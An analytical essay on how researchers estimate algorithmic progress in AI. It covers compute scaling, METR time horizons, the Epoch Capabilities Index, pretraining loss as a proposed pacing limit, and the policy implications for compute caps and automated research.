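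The 6× figure depends on which models are counted. Among notable language models, Epoch AI found that compute grew 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024. At that pace, algorithmic progress of 3× a year is only about 3.1× for every tenfold rise in compute. Compute growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020. If algorithmic progress follows compute rather than the calendar, it should have slowed at the same time, but the estimates are far too imprecise to show whether it did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common capability scale, has newer data but covers too few starting models at different levels of compute to show whether gains depend on scale.

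Compute could be linked to progress in three ways. Larger training runs can increase the gains from existing methods. More compute for experiments can help researchers find new methods. Or larger budgets may go to developers who already have better methods, in which case compute causes no progress but distorts the estimates.

### Larger runs and existing methods

The main evidence that larger training runs enlarge existing algorithmic gains comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In an August 2026 article for Forethought, Tillman used their figures to calculate how fast progress would have looked if training runs had never grown. Algorithms improved 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved 155× if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant reduces the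 annual rate of improvement from 3.5× to 1.9× and lengthens the halving time from about 7 months to about 13.

Nearly all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so even the slower rate overstates progress in a typical year. Without that switch, the halving time would be far longer.

The calculation uses the first version of the underlying paper, and Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their totals. Their latest figures for 2012 to 2023 correspond to halving times of about 11 months at 2023 levels of compute and about 30 months at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 7- and 13-month figures are therefore out of date, but progress at constant compute still looks much slower.

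### Experiments and new methods

According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Economists often model this kind of research with an equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If E grows exponentially, A eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/β times E's growth rate.

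If E stops growing, researchers still find improvements, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. With β = 1, for instance, the same experiments add the same absolute amount to efficiency every year. Starting from a rate of 3× a year, five years without growth in experiments would then bring a gain of about 6.5×, compared with 243× under the calendar reading. Limiting the size of single training runs would not cause this slowdown if companies could keep adding smaller experiments.

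*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the compute of all the models trained for the original paper. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the methods took a negligible amount, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run.

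About half of the 36 methods could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Among methods that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew 2.53× a year, so a cap that would have blocked few methods in the past could block more in the future.

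Researchers need large runs to discover some methods but not others. A small experiment would have revealed the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but probably not the Chinchilla rule's advantage over Kaplan's.

### Time horizons if compute slows

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agents can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

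They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency follows the equation above, with experimental compute as its only input. If compute for experiments and for final training runs grows at the same rate, then

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each g is an exponential growth rate and γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

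Models within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families share training methods, so comparing different sizes within a family tests whether γ is roughly constant. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope γ of about 0.45, so tenfold more compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, but less so after correcting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size.

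The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

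These delays depend on an assumption that the tests can't check. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that a constant γ is equally consistent with methods that improve with time rather than with compute. Their framework also yields an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 37×). If that rate continued regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, and with no growth in compute the horizon would still double every 14 or 15 months.

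Adding human researchers to the equation has a smaller effect. By their rough calculation, if staff numbers keep growing while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. In the original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

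### Better methods and bigger budgets

A link between compute and methods can also distort estimates of progress based on published models. Ho and colleagues' formula treats all developers as having the same methods in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) finds this hard to believe because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university laboratories all had equally good algorithms in 2025. He also argues that developers choose how much to spend after seeing how good their methods are.

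His simplified model covers only the amount of training text, D:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

L is the loss, Y is the year, and B is a constant. β now measures how much the loss falls with more text. ε is the part of a developer's method quality that the date doesn't explain, and it doesn't appear in the data. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly improvement from better methods divided by the improvement from more text.

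If developers with better methods also use more text, some of the gain from their methods looks like an effect of the text, so the estimate of β is too high and progress looks too slow. If they use less text, the estimate is too low and progress looks too fast. Both are plausible. Companies with the best data engineering may also have the best algorithms, but a company that already leads with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a huge one.

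Whitfill's proof also gives the size of the error:

$$\text{bias} = -(r + g)\,\frac{k}{v + k}$$

Here r is the true rate of progress, g is the yearly growth of ln D, k is the covariance between ln D and ε, and v is the variance of ln D around its trend over time. Because g is in the formula, the error doesn't disappear when r is zero. In a field where datasets grow quickly, a researcher could measure steady progress even if methods were not improving.

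Some evidence suggests that the error is large. In experiments that keep the method fixed, β is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean that the growth rate of efficiency is overstated about ninefold, and correcting the full 3× a year would reduce it to 1.13×. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Nevertheless, in a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho described the criticism as potentially devastating to his own paper.

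Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and dates. He set the true rate to 45% a year, compounded continuously, or 1.6× a year. The measured rate was 16.5% (1.2×) when the correlation between text and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% (2.5×) when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he let quality vary between developers.

As a remedy, he suggests assigning compute or methods at random, or finding cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of a developer's methods. Wartime orders gave economists such a case for aircraft and ships. Gundlach and colleagues also avoided the problem by training both kinds of network themselves, but only at small scale.

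### Progress in a year when training runs barely grew

In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-5, for example, used less compute for its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. This is evidence against the view that progress comes mainly from larger runs increasing the gains from old methods. In the catch-up data, a newer Qwen model beat an older one while using much less training compute, which could not have happened if efficiency depended only on the size of the run.

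Epoch AI thinks better data is probably the best explanation, though better data might itself help large models more than small ones. Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling up post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning works well only in models above a certain size, as Forethought suspects, some of the year's progress may have depended on growth in earlier years.

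Compute for experiments also grew. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The year is therefore good evidence that larger training runs are not the only source of progress, but it provides little evidence on whether progress depends on experiments. It is also only one year, and estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024.

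### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for controlling AI would limit the compute used in a training run, and their design depends on how quickly models trained under the limit would improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms and data would otherwise keep making the permitted models more capable.

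The treaty proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. After about four years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would match one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. It would take about seven years with Tillman's 13-month halving time, and a year and a half with Scher's own estimate of 20× a year for catch-up progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes 3× a year, and concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start.

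Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs would work better than these proposals assume, and there would be less need to restrict research. Plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress would work less well than assumed and have more need to restrict research. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would increase the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods easier to notice, because even a badly built version would clearly beat the older method.

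But the past rate of algorithmic progress at constant compute may be a poor guide to progress under a compute cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs were growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and Barnett's results suggest that many such searches need little compute. Developers could also keep distilling existing large models, unless the rules forbade it. These are strong reasons not to rely on the slower rate, though the proposed treaty does let its members change the thresholds later if the assumed rate proves wrong.

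### Automated research on fixed hardware

The same uncertainty affects the debate on whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R that of research effort, which combines people, experiments and the work of AI systems. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. ε_R is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. ε_C, the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one, is about 6.5.

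They assume that efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year, so the first ratio is 1. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025, based on Anthropic staff's reports of a fourfold productivity boost over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point is rising.

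The 15% figure depends directly on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The next table shows the result for two other rates, with the growth of research effort unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.9× (Tillman's rate at constant compute) | 27% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 7% |

The 9% estimate would already be above the threshold if algorithmic progress were 10× a year, but far below it at 1.9×. The right rate to use is the part of progress that comes from research and would continue on fixed hardware, which nobody has measured directly.

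In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme case, min(A, T) × T, in which fixed hardware could stop progress. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. They reply, as they do for caps, that AI researchers working on fixed hardware could look for methods that suit it.

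Epoch AI thinks limited training compute makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. AI researchers might find methods that help at every scale, or build better tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought adds that scale-dependence could make an acceleration more likely if it began after compute had grown much further, because larger training runs might allow kinds of improvement that nobody has seen. Past rates of progress would then be weak evidence for or against an acceleration.

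An experiment could settle part of this question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. They propose using AI agents because human teams would be expensive.

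## Which measurement would track growth at the frontier?

Catch-up studies only need a score that some older model has already reached, but measuring frontier progress requires a scale with problems that the strongest models can't yet solve. The scale also has to rank models from several years ago. Developers shouldn't be able to raise a score much by training for the test, and a higher score should mean that a model can do more of the work people care about. The compute compared with these scores should include post-training and the compute a model uses to answer. No measure in use meets all of these conditions.

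### Single benchmarks run out

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd recalls predicting that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September, so later models can gain at most six percentage points, however much better they are at mathematics.

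MMLU went through the same cycle more slowly. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest honest score at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU therefore separates models well only over the few years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. FrontierMath can't be used to compare earlier models, since GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero. Any yearly factor based on a threshold score on one test also covers only a short period, and practice for the test's format can inflate it.

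### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the ceiling by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model m has a single capability C_m and each benchmark b a single difficulty D_b, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

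where α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model was tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, models tested on both kinds connect them. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the scores determine only relative positions, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

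On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The record rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. (Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.)

To separate better methods from larger training runs, the researchers write capability as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where F is training compute and k is the capability gained when ln F rises by one. Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a model trained with the same compute gains Δb units. The older method could make up the difference with more compute, and would need exp(Δb/k) times as much.

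With Δb at 0.297 a year, the yearly factor is about 4.4× if k is 0.20 and about 12× if k is 0.12. The central estimate of 6× corresponds to a k of about 0.166. Δb tracks frontier progress more directly than the yearly factor does. It implies that better methods and data supplied slightly more than half of the yearly rise of 0.55 units, and larger training runs supplied the rest.

Holding Δb fixed understates how much the yearly factor depends on k. The total rise of 0.55 is much easier to observe than Δb. If k is smaller, larger runs account for less of that rise and better methods account for more. If compute grows 5× a year, the yearly factor is exp(0.55/k) divided by 5.

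| k | Yearly factor with Δb fixed at 0.297 | Yearly factor with the total rise fixed at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.4× | 3.1× |
| 0.166 | 6× | 5.5× |
| 0.12 | 12× | 20× |

The best way to measure k is to compare models within a family that share their methods but differ in size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew as compute to the power of about 0.45. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that one more unit of capability raises the natural logarithm of the time horizon by 3.69. Dividing 0.45 by 3.69 gives an indirect value for k of 0.12, at the fast end of the table. This calculation combines two noisy fits, so it is a reason to take rates above 6× seriously but not a new estimate.

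All these figures rest on the assumption that k is the same at every training scale and for every method, which is again the condition of parallel lines. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers matters less here because almost all the models in the index are Transformers. But if training models to reason helps large models more than small ones, newer methods have a larger k and the assumption is false.

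Post-training compute is a second problem because, according to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about it to work out how fast it is growing. Whenever F leaves out some of this compute, the formula counts the resulting gain as an improvement in methods. The index also doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer, so a model that reasons for an hour can get the same capability score as one that answers at once.

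Models also have different strengths, which a single score can't capture. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software work, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The formula is least reliable at the top of the scale, where few models have good scores on the newest benchmarks. The researchers think it probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Basing the score on 38 tests makes training for any one of them less useful, but training for benchmarks in general would still raise the score.

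### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that people can understand. METR calculates it by fitting a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the length of the task. The original tasks were mostly about software, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeated the calculation with nine existing benchmarks, including some on computer use, science and mathematics. It used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving system.

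| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months | 4× to 64× |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months | 1.5× |

For most of this work, the levels differ far more than the growth rates, with driving the clear exception. Agents that operate websites and desktop programs were about two years behind but improving at a similar pace. Doubling times of 2 to 6 months correspond to growth of 64× to 4× a year, and METR can't say how much of that variation is real. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times. For the mathematics contest, METR estimated them from how long test-takers should spend on each question. For benchmarks that publish only an overall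 score, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizon is not a meaningful measure for some work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. The price of freelance programming jobs was also a poor predictor of whether a model could do them.

METR warns that people may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make typical growth look faster than it is. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in any of these benchmarks.

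Horizons lengthen both when algorithms improve and when training runs get larger, so a doubling time alone doesn't measure algorithmic progress. With the 0.45 slope and compute growing 4.1× a year, a doubling time of seven months implies algorithmic progress of 3.4× a year, and a doubling time of four months implies about 25×. The second figure is probably too high. Horizons began to grow faster around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and if they spent much more compute on it, the 4.1× doesn't include that increase. Nobody has measured the slope for driving or for operating a desktop, so we can't tell from the different doubling times whether algorithms improve faster for one kind of work than another.

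METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the time horizons of the best models. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Long tasks were already scarce in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours and only 14 tasks were that long, according to *How to game the METR plot*. With so few tasks, the trend is noisy, and a developer could shift it noticeably by training a model on similar ones. By November 2026, abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

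The tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, though still neater than most jobs, because each comes with full instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so someone who already knows the project might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR also gives models enough compute for their performance to level off, so the horizon measures what a model can do regardless of cost.

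### Capability has no natural unit

The ECI of the best models has risen roughly in a straight line, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. The two measures agree closely all the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, with an R² of 0.85. For single benchmarks the median was 0.62. In minutes, the fitted relation is

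$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

By this formula, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 adds 0.49 units of capability and about 19 minutes of time horizon. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 adds 0.56 units and about 160 minutes. The second step is slightly larger than the first in capability units but about eight times as large in minutes, and no fact about the models determines which description is right.

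The spacing between models on the index comes from the S-shaped curve σ, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. The scale at each point also depends partly on which tests people chose to write, because they aim new benchmarks at tasks that are difficult for current models.

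Comparisons in compute depend less on the choice of capability scale. To find that an old method needs six times as much compute as a new one for the same capability, researchers only have to know when two models are equally capable. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that, as long as the order stays the same. Catch-up progress therefore has a clear meaning even though capability has no unit. The estimate of frontier progress, 0.297 units a year, does depend on the scale. So does the ECI's compute estimate, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with ln F on this particular scale.

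Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a related analysis, it compared several curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting from a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The agreement is some evidence of a real change, since several scales are unlikely to bend at the same time by accident. But all three measures rely on tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks.

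### Perplexity as a limit for the whole field

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers use the oldest measure, loss on held-out text, to pace their work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a shared metric and published the company's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

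*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on code from OpenAI's own codebase that its models never trained on. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

Loss does well on two of the conditions. It can rank GPT-3.5 and the latest models on the same text, and unlike a benchmark score, it has no fixed ceiling, though it does have a floor. Private text is also harder to train for than a public test.

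In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer pace and more than three years at the older one.

The bend doesn't show that researchers began finding better methods faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then used two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. Loss alone can't test this explanation, because more compute and better methods both lower it. Estimating algorithmic progress from these figures would also require each model's training compute.

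The measurement may also partly explain the shape of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. A tokeniser that packs more text into each token raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact, and has noted that recent models train more on code, which would help them on a test made of code. The post doubts that the bend is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

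### What loss leaves out

Anthropic answered in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can change the measured loss through how they set up training and format the evaluation. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

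Kaplan supported the first point with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, known as the AECI.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
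| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models made almost no progress in loss but gained 22 points on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

Losses from different developers aren't comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so only the slopes of the loss curves can be compared, as The Rupture Brief (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. A shared public text would solve this, but developers could more easily train on it.

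Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much progress does not show up in loss. He took 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and computed each base model's loss on text published after all of them had been trained, correcting for differences between tokenisers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, with an R² of 0.90.

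At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their improvement came from something other than better text prediction. The result was much the same for code, web pages and other text, which weakens the worry that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its curve.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would move effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover.

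A study that uses text prediction as its reference task, like the one behind the usual estimate of 3× a year, would miss all 6.9 points. Not all of those points are algorithmic progress, since some probably come from using more compute for post-training and longer answers.

### Developers' private indices

The companies with the strongest models can measure things that outsiders can't. Anthropic's AECI uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's index and, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI combines public benchmarks with internal ones. This lets Anthropic add harder tests as old ones become too easy, and keep them secret so that nobody can train for them.

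Google DeepMind also has an index. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the index had risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Checking that explanation would mean separating the gain due to compute from the gain due to methods, which would require the tests, the scores and the compute used for each model.

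Even evaluators with unusual access can publish little of the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings relied on it.

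Readers disagreed about METR's chart of AECI scores as soon as it appeared. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew it with different sets of models and trend lines. The chart's fast trend is 29 points a year. dprkay thinks the points fit about as well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. With so few points, whether progress seems to accelerate can depend on which models are included.

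*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures are the most useful of the three for measuring algorithmic progress, because they could supply the post-training figures that public estimates lack. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same access as its internal risk teams.

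### Retraining old methods at large scale

The direct way to measure frontier progress is to train models with old methods and a modern amount of compute, then measure their performance. This avoids guessing what an old method would have achieved, and it separates the effect of methods from the effect of compute because the experimenter sets both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small version of this test with old and new recipes and text. Epoch AI would like to see larger experiments of this kind that include data and post-training.

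An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a good training run gets about 40% of that. At $3 an hour per chip, 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $210. The last column below covers the four combinations of old or new recipe with old or new text, and includes a series of smaller runs for each so that their slopes can be compared.

| Compute of the largest run | One run | Four combinations |
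|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $210 | $900 |
| 10²² FLOP | $21,000 | $90,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million | $9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $210 million | $900 million |

These are minimum costs. Researchers would also have to tune each old method at several sizes for a fair comparison. LSTMs would cost more per operation because they process text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip idle. If chip utilization fell to 4%, an LSTM run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $210,000.

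An ordinary research grant could therefore pay for experiments that resolve much of the uncertainty about scale. In the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's gain over an LSTM grows from 14× to 90× as the LSTM's compute rises from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP. A well-tuned LSTM run of 10²⁰ FLOP would show whether the gain grows or stays near 14×, and one of 10²² FLOP would almost reach the scale at which their published total for 2023 applies.

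Old datasets are harder to scale up than old training recipes. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of around 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP uses all of OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset. That is barely more compute than the largest runs that Patel and Han trained. A run of 10²³ FLOP would have to repeat the dataset more than 60 times. A fair test would have to apply 2019 selection methods to a much larger web crawl. Old recipes can also become unstable in very large runs, and researchers would have to decide whether repairing a failed run counts as using a new method.

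Researchers could run every test on the same trained models. They could measure loss on several kinds of text, test the models on multiple-choice questions after giving them all equal training on such questions, and test them on programming and on tasks that nobody had targeted. Each test would yield a separate compute-equivalent gain for the same models, period and scales. If the gains differed by more than the noise, the task would have to be the cause, which published estimates have never been able to show.

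To account for post-training, researchers could give every base model the same modern post-training and see whether it helps the newer ones more, then vary the amount of compute used for post-training. They could also plot each score against the compute used to answer, so that a model with long reasoning doesn't look more efficient just because it uses more of its compute after training.

An outside group could do all of this up to about 10²⁴ FLOP, but only with published methods. The leading companies keep their own recipes secret, and their largest runs are more than a hundred times bigger. One of those companies could train a model again with its 2023 recipe, using 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $21 million. That is roughly 0.2% of the $9 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025.
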